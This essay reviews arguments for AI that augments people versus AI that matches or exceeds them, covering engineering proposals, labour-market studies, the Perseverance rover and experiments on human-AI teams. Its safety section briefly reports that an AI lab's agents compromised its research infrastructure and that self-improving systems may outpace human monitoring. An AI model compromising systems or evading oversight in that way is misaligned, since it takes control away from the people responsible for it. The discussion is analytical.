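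Engelbart wanted to augment human intellect because people's problems were becoming more complex. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, a later version of the argument, he wrote that the complexity of these problems was growing faster than population or economic output. He didn't think any existing theory could predict how well an augmented person would perform, so he wanted experiments.

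### The systems engineers' proposals

INCOSE set up a team on augmented intelligence in 2018, according to Petrotta's *Augmented Intelligence for Systems Engineering* (2019). Two years later, Azad Madni and William Rouse gave systems engineers more specific proposals.

Madni (2020), in *Exploiting Augmented Intelligence in Systems Engineering and Engineered Systems*, described AI's role changing from autonomous to augmented intelligence. Defence and industry had mostly used AI to replace people in routine tasks, and he wanted it to be a partner. In his book chapter, Madni added that people and AI should augment each other. For example, the software might warn the hospital's dispatcher about a crosswind, and she might tell it that a fair will fill the usual landing field on Saturday.

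A partnership of this kind needs rules about who does what, and the rules may have to change during a shift. In slides for a panel on AI4SE, McDermott (2021) cited earlier work by Madni and Madni on simulated testbeds for human-machine teams. He listed what such a testbed must handle, including models of human behaviour, estimates of a person's cognitive and emotional state, and the reallocation of tasks as the context changes. If a storm delays twenty flights at once and overloads the dispatcher, the software could take over the routine flights and leave her the ones carrying urgent samples. The designers would then have to make sure that she always knows which flights are hers, and test what happens when the software wrongly classifies her as idle because she is calm.

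Two-way augmentation can turn into replication without anyone choosing it. Every correction the dispatcher makes can become training data, so the better she is at helping the AI, the sooner it may be able to do the job without her.

Rouse (2020), in *AI as Systems Engineering Augmented Intelligence for Systems Engineers*, proposed an AI assistant for engineers' own work. He called this approach "AI as systems engineering" and presented it as a third option beside AI4SE and SE4AI. In his conceptual architecture, the assistant would have several layers of knowledge, covering the concepts, methods and tools of systems engineering, the workflow and preferences of the engineer it supports, and what she is trying to do at the moment. If she opened the requirement for the drone's battery just after someone made the cooled box heavier, the assistant would infer that she was checking the weight limit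 and show her the new total weight.

In 2020 this was a distant goal. Language models have since acquired much of the general knowledge that Rouse wanted, but knowledge of one engineer's habits takes months to build up, and the models are still weak at retaining what they learn. An assistant that knew her domain, intentions and habits would also be close to being able to do her job.

### Different strengths

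The most common argument for amplification is that people and machines are good at different things. Licklider wrote that computers were fast and accurate but bound by their programs, whereas people were slow and error-prone but flexible. *Implementing Augmented Intelligence in Systems Engineering* (Petrotta and Peterson, 2018) listed visual interpretation, abstract pattern matching and broad inference from experience among the tasks that engineers excelled at and AI did poorly. Petrotta and Peterson thought combining engineers' abilities with AI's could improve the speed and quality of engineering work by orders of magnitude.

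Any such list is partly a forecast about AI, and parts of these lists are now out of date. Language models are not inflexible in Licklider's sense, and GPT-6 Astra does well at the ARC-AGI-3 games, which require abstract pattern matching. Humans have kept more of their advantage in visual interpretation, and models still had trouble with analogue clocks in 2025. An engineer who bases a design on today's human strengths may have to redesign it within a few years.

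A more durable version of the argument comes from economics. Two partners can gain by dividing the work even if one is better at everything, as long as the better one's time is scarce. Suppose that in an hour the software can check 100 weather reports or plan 20 flights, while the dispatcher can check 5 reports or plan 10 flights. In the time the software takes to plan one flight, it could check 5 reports, while the dispatcher could check only half a report in the time she takes to plan one. She should therefore plan flights and leave the weather to the software, even though the software is faster at both.

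But this calculation assumes that the hospital can't get more of the software's time. If running a second copy costs a few pounds, the hospital can assign one copy to the weather and the other to the flights. It also leaves out the time the partners spend handing work over and explaining it to each other. Different strengths make a useful partnership possible, but only experiments can show whether a particular person and system do better together.

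### Someone has to answer for the result

Under the definition in *Augmented Intelligence*, an overview by the engineering association IEEE, a person remains the final decision-maker and supplies the ethical accountability that the algorithm lacks. If a drone drops a battery on a cyclist, for example, the cyclist will want someone to explain what happened, pay for the harm and make sure it doesn't happen again.

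Unlike the argument from strengths, this one holds even if machines do every task well. Even a machine that forecast perfectly couldn't lose a licence or stand trial. People may also want elected or appointed humans to decide whose blood sample goes first in a shortage, even if software would choose more consistently.

The person named as responsible for a decision also needs to understand it, have time to consider it and be free to refuse. A dispatcher who approves 240 flights in an eight-hour shift has two minutes for each. If the network grows to 2,400 flights, she will have 12 seconds for each, so she will approve almost everything and take the blame when something goes wrong with a flight she had no real chance to stop.

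People can also be held accountable for a system without approving each of its actions. Nobody approves each journey of a lift, yet the owner and the manufacturer can be liable if it falls. A hospital could likewise make a named manager responsible for its whole drone service. Accountability is therefore a good reason to keep people in charge of what a system is for and when it should stop, but a much weaker reason to have them approve every action.

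### Jordan's objection to imitation

The computer scientist Michael Jordan (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, objected to using the human mind as a model for what engineers should build. He described an ultrasound scan during his wife's pregnancy that showed white spots around the heart of the fetus. A geneticist said that the spots raised the risk of Down syndrome to 1 in 20. The test that could settle the matter had about a 1 in 300 chance of killing the fetus. Jordan found that the estimate came from a British study done about ten years earlier on a lower-resolution machine. He suspected that the spots were only noise picked up by the sharper machine used for his wife's scan. The couple declined the test, and the baby was healthy.

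This medical system's mistake was to apply statistics from an old scanner to a new one. The new scanner worked, and the statistics had been sound for the old one. Jordan worried that other couples were getting the same bad advice every day. They needed a system that tracks where data came from and whether they still apply, which it could do without resembling a human mind.

Jordan distinguished human-imitative AI from intelligence augmentation, such as search engines, and from "intelligent infrastructure". The latter is a network of computers, data and physical devices that makes a whole environment, such as a health service or transport system, safer or more useful. He argued that success at imitating people is neither necessary nor sufficient for either augmentation or infrastructure, pointing out that chemical engineers didn't start by building an artificial chemist to design their factories.

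Language models have weakened this argument by showing that imitation is a productive way to make tools. Developers train them to imitate human writing, and the results include translators, programming assistants and much of what people now call augmentation. An artificial chemist would also be valuable, since it could help design the factory.

Jordan's point about infrastructure has held up better. If a hundred hospital drones share airspace with helicopters, somebody has to decide how they report their positions, who has priority and what each does when the network fails. Putting a better imitation of a human pilot in every drone wouldn't settle these questions, because human pilots need air traffic control too.

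### The Turing Trap

*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) gives a political argument for amplification. While a machine needs a worker to be useful, the worker is hard to replace and can insist on a share of what they produce. If the machine can do the work alone, the worker loses that bargaining power and more of the income goes to the machine's owner. Brynjolfsson, an economist, expected the owners to gain political power as well. People who depend on the owners' generosity may then be unable to change the arrangement, which is why he called it a trap.

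He also thought replication offers less than it seems to. He imagined an inventor in ancient Greece who automated every job that existed then, such as making pots and weaving tunics. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure but no vaccines, aircraft or telephones. Most of the rise in living standards since then has come from doing things nobody could do before.

Brynjolfsson argued that markets and governments nevertheless favour automation too much. Researchers like human ability as a target because it is easy to recognise. Managers often find it simpler to put a machine into an existing job than to invent a new way of working. The US tax system also taxes wages more heavily than capital. If one firm makes a billion dollars with a thousand employees and another makes it with none, the government collects income and payroll taxes only on the first firm's wages.

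One weakness in this argument is that a tool can amplify one worker and displace another. If software lets each dispatcher handle three times as many flights but the number of flights only doubles, the hospital needs two-thirds as many dispatchers. Those who stay have more capable tools and perhaps higher pay, but the others lose their jobs. Employment depends on how much more of the service people want once it gets cheaper, which a designer can't control.

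The ownership of machines can also be separated from the question of what to build. A country could spread the income from replication by taxing capital heavily or giving every citizen shares in automated firms. Brynjolfsson would answer that workers have to win such policies while they still have some bargaining power.

### The youngest workers

Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen wrote the best-known study of whether AI is already displacing workers, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, to follow employment by age from late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and sorted occupations by how much of their work generative AI could do. Among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, employment fell 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment among older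 workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

A general slump in hiring can't easily explain this pattern, because the researchers compared workers within the same firm. If a company had stopped hiring altogether, employment would also have fallen among its young workers in less exposed jobs. The study also bears on the choice between replication and amplification, because the declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment held up where they mostly use it to assist their own work.

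In an August 2026 update whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, the three estimated that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. If the two figures measure the same thing, the gap widened by almost half in a year, though it still affected a small part of the workforce.

Remote work is a rival explanation. The jobs most exposed to AI are mainly desk jobs, which people can also do from home. Beginners learn a great deal from sitting near experienced colleagues, so a firm whose staff work from home may prefer to hire people who already know the work. That would hurt young programmers and spare older ones even if AI had no effect. In the 2025 paper, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues excluded occupations suited to remote work and found the same pattern. This is good evidence that remote work isn't the whole explanation, but the exclusion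 left few highly exposed jobs, so the evidence is weaker for programmers than for other workers. Both causes may also act together, since a firm that struggles to train beginners remotely has more reason to give their tasks to software.

The distinction between automating and assisting also needs some caution, because the researchers classified occupations by how people use an AI model in conversation. A senior programmer who works through a problem with the model counts as assisted, but her employer may still decide that she no longer needs a junior colleague.

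### High automation with high human control

Another objection is that amplification requires engineers to limit automation, so that users keep control but get slower or worse service. This objection draws on a common view of automation as a single scale, on which each step towards automation takes some control away from people. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation, from a person who does everything to a computer that decides everything and ignores the person.

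Computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) argued in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that human control and computer automation are two separate dimensions, and that designers can often achieve high levels of both.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Bicycle, piano | Digital camera |
| **Low human control** | Music box, mousetrap | Airbag, pacemaker |

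A digital camera sets the focus and exposure far faster than a photographer could, but the photographer still chooses the subject, frames it, decides when to press the button and deletes the picture if she doesn't like it. Shneiderman did not want high human control in every system, since some, such as airbags, must act before a person has time to approve them.

At the hospital, a design like this would let the software plan every route while the dispatcher sets the priorities, sees the planned flights on a map and can stop any of them. She would have more influence over the service than if she planned a few flights by hand, and the samples would arrive sooner, so control doesn't always reduce performance. Part of the argument from accountability also holds, because she can answer for the priorities she set even if she never looked at most of the flights.

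The camera is an easy case, however, because the photographer can judge the picture at a glance and a bad one does no harm. A dispatcher can't tell from a map whether a route is safe, and a bad choice can cause a crash. Her control also becomes less useful as the software improves. If its choices are usually better than hers, a typical override will make the service worse, and the hospital will need some reason other than accuracy to allow it.

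## The case for building machines that match or exceed human intelligence

Supporters of replicating human intelligence point to jobs that software does better than the person in charge, and to situations where nobody is available to decide. Their case depends on what they want to build, because "human-level AI" can mean a machine that thinks the way people do, one that can do what people can do, or a step towards one that can do more.

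A machine can match or exceed a person at a task without copying how she does it. In multiplication, for example, a program that copied a schoolchild would work digit by digit and sometimes forget to carry. A program that matched her would get the same problems right by any method. A pocket calculator far exceeds her without copying her at all. Alpcan, Erfani and Leckie (2017) similarly note in *Toward the Starting Line* that birds and planes fly differently, but the same aerodynamics applies to both.

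Human intelligence can also serve as a unit of measurement. James Watt rated steam engines in horsepower, though customers didn't expect the engines to resemble horses. Brown proposed using models of human intelligence similarly. He expected such assessments to help engineers weigh a design's intelligence against its cost and choose methods of verification and validation, and to help customers specify how much intelligence they need. He also drew on ways of assessing animals, which suit a system that needs only a few abilities. For example, the hospital might want a drone that finds its way home as reliably as a pigeon but doesn't need to hold a conversation.

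None of this requires an engineer to build an artificial person. But a measure easily becomes a target once companies compete for the highest score, and a scale that stops at the human level can't be used to rank two machines that are both above it.

### When nobody can decide in time

NASA's Perseverance rover is on Mars, which is 225 million km from Earth on average, according to *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI*. Radio signals travel about 300,000 km per second, so a message takes about 12.5 minutes to arrive, and a question and its answer take about 25 minutes. The delay changes as the planets move, and Buntz (2026), in *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*, puts the shortest one-way time at roughly 4 minutes.

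On 10 December 2025 the rover drove 246 metres in two and a half hours, or about 1.6 metres a minute. If its camera had shown a trench ahead, an operator on Earth would have seen the picture 12.5 minutes late, given the rover's average distance from Earth, and her order to stop would have taken another 12.5 minutes to arrive. By then the rover would have gone 41 metres further. Making it stop every 10 metres to wait for permission would have meant 24 stops and added ten hours to the drive, even if she had answered instantly. The rover therefore has to choose its own path between the points on its route.

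*NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (Jet Propulsion Laboratory, 2026) reports that an AI planned the rover's route without human route planners. Engineers at the laboratory used Anthropic's Claude on Earth to study pictures taken from orbit and write the list of waypoints. They then ran each route through a simulation of the rover that checked more than 500,000 variables, according to R&D World. People had planned routes by hand for decades despite the signal delay, so the delay didn't make AI necessary for this work. The AI saved the engineers time, and they kept control of what they sent to Mars.

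The delay is a conclusive argument for some autonomy, but a weaker one for general intelligence. A rover can avoid rocks without being able to do anything else. If it meets something it can't classify, it can usually stop and wait for instructions from Earth. General intelligence becomes valuable when the situation is new and waiting is dangerous or wasteful. A lander whose descent takes seven minutes can't get help from Earth in time, even when Mars is at its nearest. A probe near Neptune, about 4.5 billion km away, would wait more than eight hours for an answer. If a geyser erupted beneath it for an hour, nobody on Earth could decide in time whether it should take pictures or protect its lens. A geologist on board would know what to do, but rules written years earlier might not cover the case.

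NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, made a more modest version of this argument. Universe Today's *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days* quotes him as saying that autonomy could increase the scientific return as missions go further from Earth. The argument supports matching human judgement but gives no reason to copy how a geologist thinks. Few engineering projects are also as isolated as a probe near Neptune.

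### Doing a whole job

The economic argument for replication starts from the shortage of skilled people. If a rural hospital has one radiologist, a tool that doubles her speed still leaves nobody to read scans while she sleeps. A machine that could do her whole job could work at night, and other hospitals could run copies of it.

There is also a limit to how much tools can speed up work, which machines that do whole jobs might avoid. Even if a computer had done all of Licklider's preparation instantly, he would have worked less than seven times as fast, because the thinking would have taken him as long as before. A larger speedup would require automating the thinking too.

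OpenAI's charter commits the company to trying to build AGI directly, and its next major goal is an automated researcher. In a livestream in autumn 2025, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave dates of September 2026 for AI at the level of a research intern and March 2028 for AI that can do more advanced research, according to The Information. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, that it had reached the intern stage by its own measurements. It defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated researcher would also be able to set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026), though OpenAI says it would work under human supervision.

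OpenAI chose research partly because the gains could compound. A machine that improves AI can help build another that is better at improving AI. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) expect AI's contribution to AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years.

OpenAI's agents still fail at many research tasks. In a November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimated that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring a training run but only 25% of jobs writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people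 a long time to correct. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), staff told OpenAI that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people, although one specialist said that an agent had suggested important ones.

OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount. If they are right, 60 people with agents get at least as much done as 100 without them, so the agents make each person at least 1.67 times as productive. This large gain comes from amplifying researchers' abilities, while the greater gain from replacing researchers entirely is still a forecast. The rapid rise in success rates gives that forecast some support, but OpenAI warns that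 the mix of tasks may have changed as the models improved. Computing power would also limit the gain, since a thousand automated researchers sharing the same computers couldn't run a thousand times as many experiments.

OpenAI doesn't present replication as an end in itself. Altman and Pachocki write that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", and that people should keep deciding what is worth doing. They don't discuss the drawback that the work can then go no faster than people can decide. A company under competitive pressure will therefore be tempted to hand more of the decisions to machines.

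### One system for many jobs

A general system could also do work that is too rare or too small to justify its own software. Suppose a hospital has 200 minor office tasks, such as chasing a missing referral, and automating each one would save £5,000 a year. If software for one task costs £50,000, it takes ten years to pay for itself, and the hospital probably won't buy it. A general system that did all 200 tasks would save £1 million a year. It would also spare engineers some integration work, because even ten separate programs form 45 pairs that may need to exchange data.

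In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, expect specialized AI systems to outperform general ones. They cite AlphaFold, which made dramatic gains in predicting the shapes of proteins because its makers designed it for that one task, and they doubt that a machine that also had to fold laundry would do as well. They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every possible problem.

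The theorem is weak evidence about office work. It covers all possible problems, including countless ones with no pattern to learn, but the tasks people want done have a lot in common. For example, someone who learns to read a doctor's letter is better prepared to order supplies and book appointments. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, but say it does harm when the tasks compete for the model's capacity. A hospital might therefore do best with one general system for its correspondence and a specialized one for its X-rays.

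A system can also look general to its users but be made of specialised parts. *AGI Systems*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, treats AGI as mainly a problem of systems integration. It describes how ChatGPT passes calculations to a program that runs code and looks up current facts with a search engine. Engineers can replace one of these parts without retraining the others, and can often trace an error to the part that made it. That is harder with a single large model, where one fault could also disrupt all 200 of the hospital's tasks at once. But combining many parts brings back some of the integration work that a general system was supposed to save.

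### Building intelligence in order to understand it

Trying to build a mind can expose gaps in our theories of the mind. McCarthy and Hayes ran into the frame problem when they couldn't complete a proof about a phone call, and roboticists learned how difficult seeing and walking are by trying to build machines that could do them. People might never have noticed either difficulty by reflection alone.

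The prospect of understanding human thought is the one argument that favours copying human intelligence over the other aims. A machine that matches people by a different method may teach us little about how people think. Deep Blue, for example, searched vastly more chess positions than any grandmaster could consider. Such a machine may still reveal principles that hold for any intelligence, as wind tunnels revealed principles that apply to birds.

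Alpcan and colleagues, engineers at the University of Melbourne, wanted to find such principles with the tools of systems engineering. They argued that AGI research hadn't even begun, because nobody could define creativity, flexibility or autonomy mathematically.

Alpcan and colleagues proposed treating an AGI as the controller in a feedback loop. An observer estimates the state of the environment from sensor data, the controller chooses an action, and an actuator carries it out. The environment then changes, and the loop repeats. In the hospital's drone, the observer calculates from satellite signals and camera images that the wind has pushed the aircraft off course, the controller selects a turn, and the motors carry it out. A car's cruise control has the same structure, and they count it as intelligent "in the simplest sense", but an AGI would have to learn and adapt far more.

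The theory of dual control deals with a controller that has to learn about its environment while pursuing its goal. A drone carrying a load of unknown weight could tilt slightly after take-off and measure its response. The manoeuvre uses a little battery power but helps the drone plan the rest of the flight. The drone needs enough of these tests to prepare for a strong gust, but too many would drain the battery.

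Alpcan and colleagues add two requirements for the controller's design. It should combine neural networks with symbols that people can read, so that engineers can inspect what it has learned. It should also be a network of complex subsystems, like the cells in a body, rather than of very simple artificial neurons. They imagine the whole system keeping itself stable like a living organism, as Ashby's homeostat did on a tiny scale.

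Alpcan and colleagues use vocabulary familiar to engineers. They also argue that flexibility can be defined only in relation to an environment, which is a useful principle for writing test plans. But their proposal contains no algorithm, experiment or measure of progress, and they call their paper speculative. They thought that incremental work on mainstream AI couldn't reach AGI without a conceptual leap first. Since 2017, much of the progress has come from making neural networks larger and training them longer, although nobody fully understands how these networks work. Building a very capable machine evidently doesn't guarantee that engineers will understand it.

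### Dropping the human target

Some researchers think that both sides pay too much attention to human beings. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that human intelligence isn't general, because evolution specialised it for survival in the physical world. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest human chess player ever, yet he plays poorly compared with the best chess programs. The researchers say people think of themselves as general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

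Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system with this intelligence could learn to exceed people at anything people do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure such a system by how quickly it picks up a new skill. They accept human performance as a reference point early in development, but not as the standard for judging progress.

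Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every computable environment. They hold that a brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is true, but it matters little to an employer, because people designed nearly all existing jobs for other people, and a machine with human breadth could do most of them.

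Goldfeder and colleagues also have trouble meeting their own standards. They reject OpenAI's definition because an examiner would have to test an ever-growing list of tasks, yet their own goal covers all useful tasks, and they haven't defined usefulness. They reject copying human intelligence but firmly favour exceeding it. Their goal is more ambitious than most versions of AGI, since it requires a machine that can learn to beat people at everything they do.

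Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to any single goal of this kind. One reason, especially relevant to engineers, is "generality debt", their term for relying on a tool's flexibility to postpone decisions that somebody will eventually have to make. A company that sells an assistant for "any hospital task" can avoid saying which tasks, for which patients and with what error rate. The hospital then has to settle these questions after buying the product, when changes are expensive. Testers have a problem too, because a product meant for everything has no normal operating conditions.

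Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers pursue many specific goals and involve users and other disciplines in choosing them. They admit they can't rule out the objection that AGI only needs a better definition, such as the scored one from Hendrycks and colleagues. But they argue that people usually want AGI as a goal because it unites the field behind one large project, which conflicts with pursuing many goals. They also expect the term to attract hype however carefully researchers define it.

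They are right that the projects compete, at least for money and computers. But if the field must have a single goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is even vaguer than AGI. OpenAI's target of an automated researcher by March 2028 is more specific than either, although if OpenAI alone decides whether it has succeeded, outsiders will find that hard to check. A vague goal can still lead to specific benefits. Researchers who wanted general language models produced good translators and programming assistants without planning each one separately.

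### Safety

The most serious objection to replication is that people may lose control of what they build. An automated AI researcher makes this more likely, because it could improve its successors faster than people can check them. OpenAI calls this process recursive self-improvement. It admits that it doesn't yet know how to achieve it fully and safely, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks.

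OpenAI replies that an automated researcher can also do safety research. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an earlier OpenAI statement, said that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. This is plausible, since researchers can't study a failure that no existing system can produce. But it doesn't mean that safety research will keep up, and OpenAI says it cannot assume that it will.

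Defence against other AI is another reason to build machines smarter than people. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki writes that he expects to see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves in our lifetime", and in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he calls the need for such defences the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models. People may be too slow to stop a hostile system that attacks at a computer's speed. However, every laboratory can use the same argument about its rivals, so all of them speed up and give each other a reason to continue. Pachocki also says that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd".

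OpenAI's charter has a clause meant to prevent such a race. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But the charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, and OpenAI can decide that a rival isn't safety-conscious enough.

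Slowing work on one model may also slow AI development less than it seems to. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of its possible hacking abilities, and the computing power devoted to models of Astra's class fell by 59% in the following week. About 85% of the freed computing power went to work on other models.

Weston and Foerster (2025), who work at Meta, argue in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that laboratories should aim for AI that does research together with people, from the first idea to the experiment. They consider this safer than AI that improves itself, and easier to achieve. It would keep people informed about what is changing in each new model. It would also be slower than full automation if people became the bottleneck, so a laboratory that chose this approach would need some assurance that its rivals wouldn't overtake it.

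### Who would control the machines

Replication could also concentrate power, the danger Brynjolfsson called the Turing Trap. OpenAI's charter promises to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". Altman (2026) goes further in *Our principles*, saying the company wants to put general AI in the hands of as many people as possible and have democratic processes make the key decisions about it. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* notes that these principles emphasize economic and social questions more than the charter did, and long-term safety less.

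Wide access would spread many of the benefits. A small clinic with a good AI medical assistant would depend less on a distant specialist. But customers wouldn't control the system, since its owner could raise the price, change how it behaves or withdraw it. Altman also says that OpenAI may sometimes have to give up some user empowerment to make society more resilient.

Access is unlikely to be equal either. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. The top tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day. Few universities could spend that much on each researcher, let alone a rural hospital on its dispatcher. Prices per task may fall quickly, but the companies that own the computers could then run more agents too. Giving everyone a personal AGI would not by itself stop power from concentrating if those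 companies kept thousands of better ones for themselves.

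## Whether people with AI do better than either alone

When the hospital's dispatcher overrides the software, she either corrects a mistake or spoils a good decision. Researchers can measure how often people do each, and have run hundreds of experiments on people working with AI.

### The test a team has to pass

Most of these experiments compare people who have AI with people who don't. That shows whether AI amplifies people, but a hospital could also let the software work alone. The test of complementarity is stricter because the team must do better than both the person alone and the AI alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) formally defines complementarity by comparing the errors of the person, the AI and the team.

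Suppose an AI answers each question first and a person reviews its answer. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *o* the share of its right answers that she wrongly overrides, and *c* the share of its errors that she corrects. Then

team accuracy = a(1 − o) + (1 − a)c

The first part counts the right answers she leaves alone, and the second counts the errors she corrects. Suppose she overrides 10% of the right answers, corrects 60% of the errors, and would score 80% alone. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, the team scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 81%, better than either alone. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the team scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 87%, better than her 80% but worse than the AI's 90%.

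| AI alone | Team | Most accurate choice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 78% | Person alone (80%) |
| 70% | 81% | Team |
| 80% | 84% | Team |
| 90% | 87% | AI alone |
| 99% | 89.7% | AI alone |

She reviews equally well in every row, but a better AI leaves her fewer errors to catch and more right answers to override by mistake. Her review improves on the AI only while *a* is below c/(c + o), which is 0.6/0.7, or about 86%. The team beats her own 80% only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. The team is therefore better than either alone only while the AI's accuracy is between 67% and 86%, and an improving AI will pass through that range. To improve on an AI that is right 99% of the time, she would have to override fewer than 1 in 165 of its right answers.

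In practice, *o* and *c* aren't fixed. A reviewer may learn to trust a better AI and override it less, or the AI's few remaining errors may be harder to spot. The formula also treats all errors as equally bad, but a hospital might accept a few more late samples if the dispatcher catches the one flight that would have hit a power line.

### What hundreds of experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Measured by Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, teams of people and AI scored 0.64 above people alone but 0.23 below whichever of the two did better alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team scored at about the 41st percentile of its better member's scores.

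The results depended on the task. Teams scored 0.27 below their better member when choosing from a fixed set of options, and 0.19 above when creating something, such as a text or an image. Only 34 results came from creation tasks, so that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is unlikely to be. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes inspiration with routine filling-in, so the person and the AI can each do part of it. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

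Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered even more. Teams scored 0.46 above their better member when the person was stronger and 0.54 below it when the AI was. In one of the studies, people used an AI with 73% accuracy to spot fake hotel reviews and to identify birds. On the reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than if they had accepted all its answers. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

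According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), those experiments mostly used simple classifiers, so their results might not apply to language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, teams of people and AI scored 0.53 above people alone. Only 171 of those results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in these the teams scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

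AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers for *AutoAnalysis*. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some individual figures may be wrong, though the totals resemble those that people compiled by hand in 2024. The analysis covers only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of the models in it are old.

Both analyses are also biased towards AI working alone. They can compare a team only with an AI that can do the whole task, so they leave out tasks that neither partner can do alone. Such tasks may be common in a hospital or an engineering office, where much of the work is talking to people and finding out what the problem is.

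### Doctors who had the right answer available

In the best-known medical trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with either the usual reference works or those plus GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial was small, so the true benefit to the doctors could have been as large as 8 points or slightly negative. But a doctor who had copied GPT-4's best answers would have scored far higher than most of those who consulted it.

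One possible reason is that people override the AI when it is right. Goh and colleagues suggested that doctors fixed on their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. Goh and colleagues also suggested that doctors wrote poor prompts and so got worse answers than the researchers did. Their trial didn't test either explanation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites other research in which people discounted an AI's advice when it was right.

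This result is weaker evidence for replacing doctors than it seems. Someone had already taken each patient's history, examined them, ordered tests and written up the findings, so GPT-4 worked alone only on the last part of the job. The result and the model are also old, although a newer model would probably widen the gap between the AI and the unaided doctors.

### Over-reliance and shared errors

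Two experiments from 2026 tested whether people can catch the mistakes of more recent models. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions about science, long documents, facts and deception. The model got 68.9% right, and a majority vote of online participants got 49.9%. When software chose between the two answers based on how confident each was, accuracy rose only to 69.3%.

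People were right where the model was wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, so even if the software had always chosen correctly between their answers, accuracy would have risen only to about 78%. The model was also about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so its confidence was little help in identifying the wrong ones.

Xu and colleagues then showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions it was least confident about. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. But that lead is less than one question out of 122, and most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. When the model was wrong, people's accuracy didn't improve by more than chance could explain.

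In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found more potential benefit from combining people and AI. Their 416 participants judged 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. Panels of three people got 62.5% right without help, and Anthropic's Sonnet model got 65.3%. Choosing the right answer every time either the panel or the model had it would have scored 78.0%. The researchers chose tasks that models find hard, so people probably had more to contribute than they would in ordinary work.

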